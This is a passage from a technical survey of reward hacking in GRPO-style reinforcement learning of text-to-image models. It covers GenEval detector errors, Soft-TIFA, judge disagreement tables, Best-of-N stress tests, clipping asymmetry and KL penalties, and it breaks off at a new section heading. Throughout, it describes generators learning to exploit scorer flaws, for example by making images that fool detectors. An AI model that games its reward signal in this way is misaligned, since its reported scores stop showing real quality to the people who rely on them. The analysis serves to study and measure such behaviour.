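Flow-GRPO training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, far above Gemini's 0.75. If the detector missed 19% of every generator's correct images, even a flawless generator would score 0.81. To reach 0.95, the trained model must make correct images that the detector recognises more reliably, wrong images that it accepts, or both. Part of the gain may therefore come from fitting the detector.

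Human labels could measure that part. People would have to judge images that the base model and the trained model made from the same prompts and random seeds, without knowing which model made which. The change in $h$ is the real improvement. A fall in $m$ would mean that the trained model draws objects in ways that are easier to detect, which inflates the gain but does little harm. A rise in $f$ would mean that the trained model had learned to make images that fool the detector.

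*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) comes close to this design. The study used both the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the base model, with 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Three people labelled the images without knowing the study's hypotheses or which model had made each image. Two of them, both researchers, gave the same verdict on 98 of the 100 images they both labelled. For each prompt in the first check, the labellers saw one random image from the trained model and one base-model image that a vision-language model had picked from 16.

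People found the picked base images 5.5 points less accurate than the trained model's, and 6.5 points less accurate in a second check with new images. Bhatnagar also ran GenEval's rules with a different detector, OWLv2, on the images from the first check. This scorer's gap was almost twice the one people found, because it missed more of the base model's correct images than of the trained model's. That is the difference in $m$ that the inference predicts. OWLv2 was not used in the training, so the trained model's images seem to be easier for detectors in general.

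Much of the improvement is still real. On prompts that ask for a position, such as one object left of another, people judged a single image from the trained model correct 92% of the time. They found at least one correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of these prompts. On the other four fifths of the prompts, at least one of the first three base-model images was correct about as often as a single image from the trained model.

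Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, reach a similar result on GenEval's own prompts, using the detector and no human labels. They counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object. The share of correct images on position prompts rose from 16% to 94%, and the earlier human labels make that rise believable. They also found a small, clear case of a model fitting the detector. For "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy. The detector labels it a teddy bear, which is a separate class, so the image fails, though a person might well have accepted it. A version trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the base model learned to draw a bear that the detector labels as a bear, in one pale style.

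How much of the 32-point gain comes from fitting the detector is still unknown. Bhatnagar's labellers saw base images that a model had already selected, so their labels don't give the error rates for ordinary base images. OWLv2 is also not the detector that supplied the reward.

The study shows some checks that take little work and can be made before relying on a scorer. Bhatnagar tested candidate objects on real photographs and kept only those that both automatic judges, the OWLv2 scorer and a vision-language model, found in at least 80% of their photographs. The two judges counted accurately up to five objects but not six or seven, so no prompt asked for more than five. A hand check of 50 images that both judges passed found all 50 correct. False passes are therefore unlikely to exceed about 6% of the images that pass both judges, but the check doesn't show how a generator trained against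 the judges would behave.

### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts. They measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of atoms, where an atom is an object, a count, an attribute or a relation, so "three pink pigs" has three. The benchmark has 100 prompts at each length from three to ten atoms. The prompts include counts up to seven and relations such as "behind" and "chasing", and half of the 40 objects are not in COCO. In the human study, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

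Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question for each atom, written from a template, and records the probability $a_i$ that the model gives to the right answer. It then averages the $N$ probabilities in one of two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} a_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates what fraction of the atoms are right, and the geometric mean (GM) estimates whether the image matches the whole prompt. For atom scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the AM is 1.9/3, or 0.63, and the GM is the cube root of 0.081, or 0.43.

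The two means would also affect training differently. Raising the failed atom's score from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the arithmetic mean by 0.03 and the geometric mean from 0.43 to 0.55. Raising one of the good atoms from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the arithmetic mean by the same 0.03, but the geometric mean only rises to 0.45. A generator trained on the arithmetic mean could therefore keep improving the atoms it already gets right.

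With the geometric mean, however, one confident error by the judge can ruin the score. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong number of both bicycles and cows for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The judge gave almost no probability to either count matching the prompt, and the image scored 0.71 on the arithmetic mean and 0.01 on the geometric mean. The low geometric mean is fair here because the judge was right about the counts. But on verbs such as "chasing", the judge was far stricter than people, with an average score of 31.4 against their 65.0.

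Kamath and colleagues compared scorers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, the geometric mean reached 94.5%, the arithmetic mean 93.0%, VQAScore 92.4% and the original TIFA 91.6%. The geometric mean's lead over VQAScore comes mostly from images made with rewritten prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore was slightly better than the geometric mean, at 91.2% against 90.6%.

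These figures overstate how useful a scorer would be for GRPO, because they compare images across prompts of very different difficulty. People judged 58% of Gemini's images correct on prompts with three atoms and 4% on prompts with ten. At these rates, a scorer that ignored the image and gave shorter prompts higher scores would reach an AUROC of about 75% on Gemini's images. It would be useless in GRPO, which only compares images generated from the same prompt. A tester should compute AUROC separately for each prompt that has both correct and wrong images, then average the results.

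A good AUROC also says little about the average score. The geometric mean gave Gemini 44.6 where people gave 31.0.

Judges that answer questions can also drift from human judgment. Kamath and colleagues tried three versions of the same judge, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA lost less agreement, perhaps because the answer to a narrow question depends less on the rest of the picture. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to see, and all three judges belong to the Qwen family. The pattern still matters for reinforcement learning, where the judge stays fixed while the generator changes, so the trained generator is always newer than its judge.

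### Errors hidden by a good ranking

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, tested a stronger judge in more detail. Their benchmark gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an image, the prompt and a list of requirements, and Gemini marks each requirement as met or not. Five annotators independently judged 1,200 pairs of one image and one requirement. Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority on 86% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53. Agreement between each annotator and the majority of the other four was 94.8%, with a kappa of 0.78.

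Of the 168 disagreements, 95 were requirements that Gemini failed and people passed, and 73 were the reverse. The human scores for the ten generators in the test imply that people passed 992 of the 1,200 cases and failed 208. Gemini therefore failed about 10% of the requirements that people passed, and passed 35% of those that people failed, which is the rate that matters more for reward hacking. These rates suggest that Gemini was lenient, although Wang and colleagues read the 95 to 73 split as a moderately conservative tendency.

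The researchers also sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Main cause | Gemini passed, people failed | Gemini failed, people passed |
|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or a logical combination | 20 | 28 |
| Ambiguous position, relation or action | 19 | 22 |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 |
| Misread or badly drawn text | 8 | 14 |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 |

Some of these would be hard to fix with a better judge. People agreed with each other least on the kinds of requirement where Gemini did worst, such as logical reasoning. GPT-5.6 judged the same 1,200 cases and did only slightly better than Gemini, at 87%.

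These errors had almost no effect on the benchmark's main purpose, which is to rank generators. Gemini and the annotators ranked the ten generators in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open judge that passed 62% of the requirements that annotators marked as failed, reached a correlation of 0.90. Each generator's score is an average over 120 cases, and a judge that is too lenient with every generator can still rank them correctly. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on, because training changes the generator to produce more of the pictures the judge is lenient about.

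The two purposes also need different numbers of labels. Wang and colleagues found that 100 to 200 labelled cases gave an unreliable ranking of ten generators, and that 600 to 800 were enough for a correlation of about 0.9 with the full human ranking. The precision of an estimate of $f$ depends on the number of wrong images. With 208 of them, the 35% estimate is uncertain by six or seven points either way, if the cases are independent. A random sample of 200 cases would contain only about 35 failures, which would raise the uncertainty to about 16 points. It therefore makes sense to label extra images that seem likely to be wrong, especially those with high scores.

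Averages over all kinds of prompt can also hide categories where a judge is useless. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 27 specific ways in which generators fail, and labelled the images from five generators by hand. They counted a VQAScore above 0.9 as a pass and compared it with the human labels on prompts where at least one generator had succeeded and one had failed. Agreement was 57.7% on average, 84% for matching colours to objects, and under 30% for short and long text. A different threshold would change these figures, but VQAScore can also put images in the wrong order, and GRPO learns from that order. For "a person hitting a hard drum that has sand on the drum", only one of the five images was correct. VQAScore gave it 0.909, but gave two of the wrong images 0.954 and 0.967.

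One cause may be that VQAScore includes the prompt in its question. Hayes and colleagues observed that, for some kinds of failure, judges were more likely to say an image matched the prompt once they had seen the prompt. Their method therefore hides it from the vision-language model. For "three dogs", a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", the vision-language model answers, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. This raised average agreement to 67.4%. Performance was near human level on counting and long text, but below 50% on surreal scenes. The judges often overlooked distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions.

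### Distorted pictures and detailed pictures

The tests so far check whether a picture matches its prompt. A scorer also needs to detect flaws that the prompt doesn't mention. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, but one is clean and the other has visible artifacts, such as duplicated limbs or bent objects. For each pair, a scorer gets one point if it scores the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

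| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tied | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM, a judge fine-tuned to check the match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA, an image-quality score | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

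The accuracy column combines two problems: ties and higher scores for the damaged image. Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward mostly give the clean and damaged images the same score. When their scores differ, both rate the clean image higher in 78% of pairs. In training, a tie gives the generator no signal to avoid the damage. HPS almost never ties, but its result of 108 to 94 could easily be due to chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA rate the damaged image higher more often than chance would explain, so training on them could directly reward damage.

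For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the damaged one 0.290. ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and the detector gave both 0.9. Hong and colleagues also built ArtifactReward, a judge for artifacts, which reached an accuracy of 0.80. Someone working with a particular generator can make a similar set from that generator's failures, and 200 pairs are enough to distinguish a useful scorer from random guessing.

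A scorer can also have the opposite problem and give low scores to good pictures because they contain more than the prompt asked for. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, had a language model expand short prompts, generated detailed images from the expanded versions, and scored them against the original prompts. CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward often gave these images lower scores than plainer ones.

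They explain this with an approximate model of CLIP's score. Let $I(v;t)$ be the information that the image $v$ shares with the text $t$, and $I(v|t)$ the information that only the image contains:

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two images show all of them. A plain image with 5 additional units scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9}$, or 0.67. A detailed one with 12 additional units scores $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16}$, or 0.50. Once a generator reliably draws what the prompt asks for, the easiest way to raise such a score is to draw less additional detail.

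The size of the effect varies between scorers. Ba and colleagues measured how often each one ranks the detailed image above an image that people had preferred in an earlier comparison. Plain CLIP did so in 52.8% of cases, ImageReward in 58.0%, HPSv2 in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. The two best scorers therefore fail to do so in about a quarter of cases. The researchers also count the detailed image as better because of how they made it, regardless of what a particular person might think of the pair. Their own scorer ranks it first in 100% of cases. People rarely agree so completely about which picture is better, so this result suggests that the detailed images are easy to recognise.

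### Best-of-N as a stress test

All of these tests use a sample of ordinary images, but training pushes the generator towards the images with the highest scores. A scorer can be right about most images and wrong about the few it scores highest. Best-of-$N$ selection checks for this without any training. The base model makes $N$ images for each prompt, the scorer selects the one with the highest score, and a person judges whether it is correct. The tester then repeats this with a larger $N$. If the highest scores are reliable, accuracy rises or levels off as $N$ grows. If accuracy falls while the winning score keeps rising, the scorer is giving its highest scores to incorrect images.

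One labelled pool of images per prompt is enough for the whole curve. With $n$ images in order of score, the image in place $i$ wins a random draw of $N$ with probability

$$P_i(N) = \binom{n-i}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

and the expected accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the correct images. Suppose that a scorer ranks eight pictures for "a photo of four giraffes" as wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. A random picture is correct half the time. The best of two is correct 61% of the time, the best of four 49%, and the best of eight never. Yet the AUROC for this prompt is 69%, comfortably above guessing. A real test would average such curves over many prompts, since one bad favourite proves little.

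The detailed evidence on when such curves turn down comes from language models. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average quality of the best of $N$ as

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at rank $u$, with 1 as the top score. At $N = 64$, about half of the weight lies in the top 1% of scores. The curve can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and a fault confined to the top 1% stays nearly invisible until $N$ approaches 100.

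Whether picking the highest-scored output from more candidates improves quality depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. If a score is the true quality plus a bell-shaped error that is equally wide for every output, picking from more candidates keeps helping. If large errors are somewhat more common than that, the quality of the pick levels off but stays above that of a random one. If very large errors are much more common, the highest scores eventually come from errors alone, and the pick is no better than a random one. The pick can even be worse than random if the errors are widest for bad outputs. The same mathematics applies to pictures and text, but Gui and colleagues measured the errors of text scorers only.

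In their experiments on public sets of model answers, clear downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also produced one deliberately by hiding the question from a scorer of mathematics answers. Accuracy then peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Ordinary rank accuracy and their special measure for the top of the range were about equally good at predicting where a limit on $N$ would help, so the stress test supplements AUROC rather than replacing it.

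For images, Bhatnagar's labels offer a limited check up to 16 candidates. On prompts that don't involve position, the vision-language model's pick from 16 base images was about as accurate as one image from the trained model, so its scores were still useful there. The study also shows why people should grade the picks. A second vision-language model marked more of the first model's mistakes as correct, and its grades showed no gap between the picked base images and the trained model's. Zhang and Liu report that, on every GenEval skill except position, picking from eight base images recovers nine tenths of the gain from training. But the same detector both picks and grades the images, so this result cannot reveal the detector's errors.

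A falling curve is a good reason not to train on a scorer. A rising curve is weaker evidence in the scorer's favor, because selection can only pick from the base model's own images, while training can produce images that the base model doesn't make. Zhang and Liu found 31 position prompts that the base model never got right in 32 attempts, and the trained model got them right 93% of the time. Training could also produce new kinds of faulty images that no pool of base-model images would contain.

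## How training magnifies small scoring errors

GRPO changes the generator after every batch, so each new batch contains more images like the ones that scored well before. Over thousands of updates, a scoring error that affected few of the base model's images can come to affect most of the trained model's.

### One GRPO update

In the method of Liu and colleagues, the current generator makes a group of $G = 24$ images for one prompt $c$, and the program stores every half-finished image along the way. The scorer then gives each finished image $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the program computes the image's advantage:

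$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An image's advantage is positive if it scores above the group's average, and training then makes the denoising steps that led to the image more probable, or less probable if it scores below. Every step of an image gets the same advantage.

To track how far the probabilities have moved, the program computes a ratio for each step:

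$$r_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the generator that made the images and $p_\theta$ is the version that training is adjusting, so the ratio starts at 1. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over all images and steps:

$$\min\big(r_t^i A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_t^i,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

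The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\delta$ to $1+\delta$ with the nearest limit. If an image has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above $1+\delta$ brings no further gain, so training stops raising it. If the advantage is negative, training stops lowering the ratio once it falls below $1-\delta$. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch of scores can change the generator.

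The randomness that Liu and colleagues added to flow-matching models is needed for these ratios as well as for variety, because the probability of a deterministic step is expensive to compute. With fresh noise $\epsilon$ at every step, the rule for a step of length $\Delta t$ is

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

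where $v_\theta$ is the model's predicted direction from image to noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the fresh noise. The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the image, so each step removes a little extra old noise to make room for the new. The next image is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre $\mu_\theta$ and spread $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, and its probability is easy to compute.

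Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and tried several values of $a$ on the text task. The reward rose slowly at $a = 0.1$ and much faster at 0.7. Raising $a$ as far as 1.0 did not help further, and noise beyond that degraded the images so much that every reward was zero.

The last term in the objective, the KL penalty, compares each step's bell curve with the one the base model would have produced. Both have the same spread, so the penalty has a simple exact form. With the choice of $\sigma_t$ above, it is

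$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} = k_t\, \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{base}} \rVert^2, \qquad k_t = \frac{(2+a^2)^2}{8a^2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,\Delta t$$

The penalty is the squared distance between the directions the two models predict, multiplied by a factor $k_t$ that depends only on the step. It is zero when the models agree and quadruples when the distance between their predictions doubles. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, which was 0.04 for GenEval and text and 0.01 for PickScore.

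For steps of equal length, the factor is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. The penalty for the same disagreement is therefore 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$, when the image is nearly finished, as at $t = 0.9$, when it is mostly noise. The penalty restrains changes to fine detail much more than changes to the overall layout.

### Scores that barely differ

Suppose four images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is about 0.071, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Four images that score 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.800 have a standard deviation of about 0.00071 and get the same advantages. People might see no difference in quality within the second group, but that group affects the generator as much as the first.

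The effect of a small score gap depends on its cause. If the gap is random, as when a judge grades the same image differently the second time, it favours different features in different groups and mostly cancels out over many prompts. Random gaps slow training but don't push the generator in any particular direction.

A consistent scoring bias accumulates over training. Suppose a scorer gives darker images an extra 0.001. If half the images in a group are darker and the images are otherwise equal, the dark ones get an advantage of +1 and the light ones −1. If real differences in quality give the group a standard deviation of 0.1, the same bias raises a dark image's advantage by only about 0.01. Small biases therefore matter most when the images in a group are about equally good, which becomes more common as the generator improves.

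Pass-or-fail scores can also magnify a single error, because the rarer result in a group gets the larger advantage. If half of 24 images pass, each image gets an advantage of +1 or −1. If 23 pass and one fails, the failure gets −4.8 and each of the others gets +0.2, even if the failed image is correct and the detector missed a giraffe. Partial credit doesn't reduce the penalty, because a single 0.75 among 23 perfect scores also gets −4.8. Similarly, a wrong image that passes when the other 23 fail gets +4.8.

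Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the effect of near-equal scores an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They write $\Delta R_i$ for an image's reward minus the group's mean and $\sigma_R$ for the group's standard deviation. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the update is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t} \nabla_\theta\big(r_t^i\,\Delta R_i\big)\right]$$

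where $T$ is the number of steps. The factor $1/\sigma_R$ seems to imply that updates grow without limit as the scores converge. They don't, because $\Delta R_i$ shrinks in proportion, and the squared advantages in a group always average 1. Near-ties get as much weight as large differences, but no more.

The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images in each group. When they trained against HPSv2, a version of the HPS preference model, the score kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2 gave the images in a group more similar scores than UnifiedReward did, and training against it degraded images sooner. This fits the explanation, but the two scorers could differ in many other ways. The evidence of damage is also mostly visual. The model trained on HPSv2 followed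 prompts less well than the base model, but its PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores were slightly higher.

Wang and colleagues ran a better test, which kept UnifiedReward and changed only how training used its scores. They replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it outscored. The images darkened much less, and the GenEval score, which was not used in training, rose from 67.3 to 68.1. The original way of using the scores must therefore have caused some of the damage.

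However, the test doesn't show that near-ties were to blame. The scores 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 and 0.800 become win rates of 1, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. The program standardises these too, and the advantages come out as +1.61, −0.23, −1.15 and −0.23, so a gap of 0.001 still has a large effect. What win rates do limit is the influence of one unusually high score. In a group of eight without ties, the best image gets an advantage of 1.53, while raw scores can give it up to 2.65. That limit may explain the improvement better than any change in how training treats near-ties. (Training on a judge that compares images in pairs improved the results further, at the cost of more computation.)

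### When clipping works on only one side

Clipping is meant to limit the damage from one batch of misleading scores. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in flow-matching models, clipping fails to restrain the updates that favour high-scoring images.

The reason they give comes from the bell curves. Let $\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_\theta$ be the difference between the centres of the old and new curves. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

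$$\log r_t = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The first term is never positive, so it shifts the ratios below 1. The second depends on the random noise and is positive as often as negative. The shift and the spread of the ratios both vary with the noise level, so a single clip range can't suit every step.

During Flow-GRPO training, the researchers recorded no clipping at the upper limit but a great deal at the lower limit, all of it at the last step in their plots. Training could therefore keep making high-scoring images more probable, but clipping often stopped it from making low-scoring images less probable.

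The formula alone doesn't explain such a large shift. An exact probability ratio averages 1 over images from the old generator. Wang and colleagues also report that the ratios typically stay within 0.001 of 1, so the squared term should be tiny compared with the random one. The squared term could still dominate if the program averages the log-probability over all the numbers in an image instead of adding them up, because the ratio then stays near 1 even when the two bell curves have moved well apart. The imbalance in clipping is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

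GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio by adding the squared term back and multiplying by the spread of the noise:

$$\log \hat r_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\log r_t + \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\right) = -\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon$$

The corrected ratios lie on both sides of 1, and clipping occurs about equally at both limits. The method also divides each step's contribution by $\Delta t$, because some steps would otherwise dominate the update. Under Flow-GRPO, the gradient's size varied about 20-fold between steps, and the two changes together reduced this to about 2.5-fold.

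The table compares training with and without the correction, after the same number of updates and without a KL penalty. For FLUX.1-dev, the uncorrected method was DanceGRPO, which is similar to Flow-GRPO and adds the same amount of noise at every step. The quality columns show the average of three preference scores not used in training (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the base model scores 1.

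| Base model | Training reward | Reward, uncorrected | Reward, corrected | Quality, uncorrected | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
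| FLUX.1-dev | Text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The correction preserved more quality in every case, while the training reward stayed almost the same. People who compared 100 pairs of images for GenEval and for text also preferred the corrected models' images. But the corrected runs used lower learning rates, a third of the original for Stable Diffusion and two thirds for FLUX, so smaller updates may explain part of the difference. In a comparison in the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, the method also learned faster than Flow-GRPO when both used a KL penalty.

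Quality still fell by 11% when Stable Diffusion was trained on GenEval with the correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove hacking that comes from the scorer's own limits. Clipping at both ends reduces how far a bad score moves the generator in each update, but the generator still moves in the wrong direction.

### Why training reaches images that the scorer misjudges

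*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference model learns from a finite set of human judgements and is accurate only for images like the ones people judged. It may score a very different image far too high or far too low, because nothing in its training corrects those scores. Reinforcement learning ignores the unusual images that score too low and teaches the image generator to produce more of the ones that score too high.

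Flow-GRPO adds another mismatch. During training, the scorer rates images generated in 10 steps, which Liu and colleagues describe as having shifted colours and blurred details, while users see images generated in 40. Training still works because every image in a group has these defects, but a scorer that reacts oddly to blur could favour features that are absent from the 40-step images.

A formula that He and colleagues use shows how a rare error can take over. If training maximises a score $s(x)$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result is a generator that makes image $x$ with probability

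$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\; e^{\,s(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two images are equally likely under the base model and the scorer wrongly gives one an extra 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.04$ the overrated image becomes about 12 times as likely as the other.

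As an invented example, suppose that a base model makes three kinds of picture for "a photo of four giraffes". About 70% have the wrong number of giraffes, and both the scorer and people rate them 0.5. Another 30% are correct, and both rate them 0.8. One in 10,000 has heads and necks without bodies, which the scorer rates 1.0 and people rate 0.1. As $\beta$ falls, $1/\beta$ rises and the score has more influence:

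| $1/\beta$ | Wrong number | Correct | No bodies | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 70% | 30% | 0.01% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 98% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.03% | 88% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 40 | under 0.01% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 12% | 88% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The scorer is the same in every row. At first nearly all the gain is real, because correct pictures replace ones with the wrong number. Once those are almost gone, the score can rise further only if bodiless giraffes replace correct pictures. Between 20 and 30, the average score rises by only 0.02 while the human rating falls by 0.07. (These values of $\beta$ don't correspond to Flow-GRPO's settings, because GRPO standardises its rewards.)

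Tests on the base model would probably miss this fault. A sample of 500 images has a 95% chance of containing no bodiless giraffes, and best-of-16 selection would pick one for only 0.16% of prompts.

The generator's distance from the base model is not enough to predict the harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point about language models: a model can move far without harm in a direction where its scorer stays accurate, but even a small move can be harmful if it concentrates on wrongly scored outputs that the base model already produced readily. In the giraffe example, if one picture in 100 had lacked bodies at the start, such pictures would make up half of the output at a $1/\beta$ of about 17 instead of 40.

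### Back-propagation through the scorer

GRPO treats the scorer as a black box that takes in an image and returns a number. If the scorer is a neural network with a smoothly varying output, developers can also train through it directly. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which for images is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x s(x,c)\; \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

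The first factor measures how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The second measures how each pixel would change if the generator's parameters changed. To compute the second, the program works backwards through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and can produce gradients that vanish or explode. In simulated robot tasks included in the survey, a method that trained this way averaged 28.6 out of 100, while one that avoided it averaged 43.8. Those tests compared how well the methods learn and did not measure reward hacking.

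Only some scorers allow this choice. PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and VQAScore's probability all vary smoothly with the pixels. Object counts and edit distances change in jumps, so they give no useful gradient.

Direct back-propagation probably gets hacked sooner than a policy gradient. A policy gradient can only make images like those the generator has already produced more or less probable, so training can reinforce a flaw in the scorer only after some image happens to exploit it. Back-propagation can move the generator directly towards a flaw because it computes which pixel changes would raise the score, including changes that no sampled image contains and that people would see as noise or a colour cast.

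In some cases, GRPO may magnify small scoring errors more than methods that backpropagate through the scorer. When an image is already good and its score hardly responds to further changes, the gradient through the scorer is small, so the update is small too unless the optimiser rescales it. GRPO standardises the scores, which enlarges the same tiny differences to full size.

It is plausible but unproven that direct back-propagation gets hacked sooner than GRPO. He et al. cite work on direct back-propagation as an example of generators that learn extreme saturation or visual noise, but training against HPSv2 with GRPO also produced oversaturated images. The survey's comparison of text-to-image results covers only the GRPO family. A fair test would train the same base model on the same scorer with both methods, then have people rate images from saved versions with equal scores. Comparing the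 methods after equal numbers of updates would be misleading, because one may raise the score faster.

### How far and how fast scores now rise

Nahim and colleagues collected reported results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which starts at 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text accuracy. The numbers come from separate papers with different settings, so small gaps between methods mean little.

| Method | Training steps | GenEval | Text accuracy |
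|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 | not reported |
| AWM | not reported | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GRPO-Guard | 1,860 for GenEval, 480 for text | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| SuperFlow | 1,846 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

TempFlow-GRPO gives different denoising steps different weights and has the highest GenEval score. AWM (Advantage Weighted Matching), one of the newer methods that weight whole images instead of separate steps, has the highest text score, which it reached in 79 GPU-hours. Its developers report training 8 to 24 times faster than with Flow-GRPO. SuperFlow varies the number of images per prompt. Its scores come from a comparison after a fixed number of steps, so they don't show what it could score with more training.

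Part of the difference in speed comes from training without the KL penalty, which helps protect image quality. GRPO-Guard's runs had no KL penalty, and neither did the uncorrected Flow-GRPO run that reached 0.94 on GenEval after 1,860 steps and lost 16% of its quality score. Wang and colleagues also tested TempFlow-GRPO's weighting on the text task, where it raised the reward faster than standard Flow-GRPO, but quality began to fall much earlier.

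At these levels, a scorer's mistakes make up a larger share of the training signal. If each image has a 97% chance of passing, about half of all groups of 24 contain no failures and provide no signal. Most of the other groups contain exactly one failure, which gets an advantage of −4.8. If the detector failed that image by mistake, the strongest push in the group moves the model away from a correct image.

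## What over-optimised images look like

The visible signs of over-optimisation depend on the reward. Preference models tend to produce garish colours, detectors bare scenes, and text recognisers pictures dominated by lettering. Different causes can produce the same symptom, so it isn't always possible to tell from the images alone which scorer is responsible.

### Four rewards on one generator

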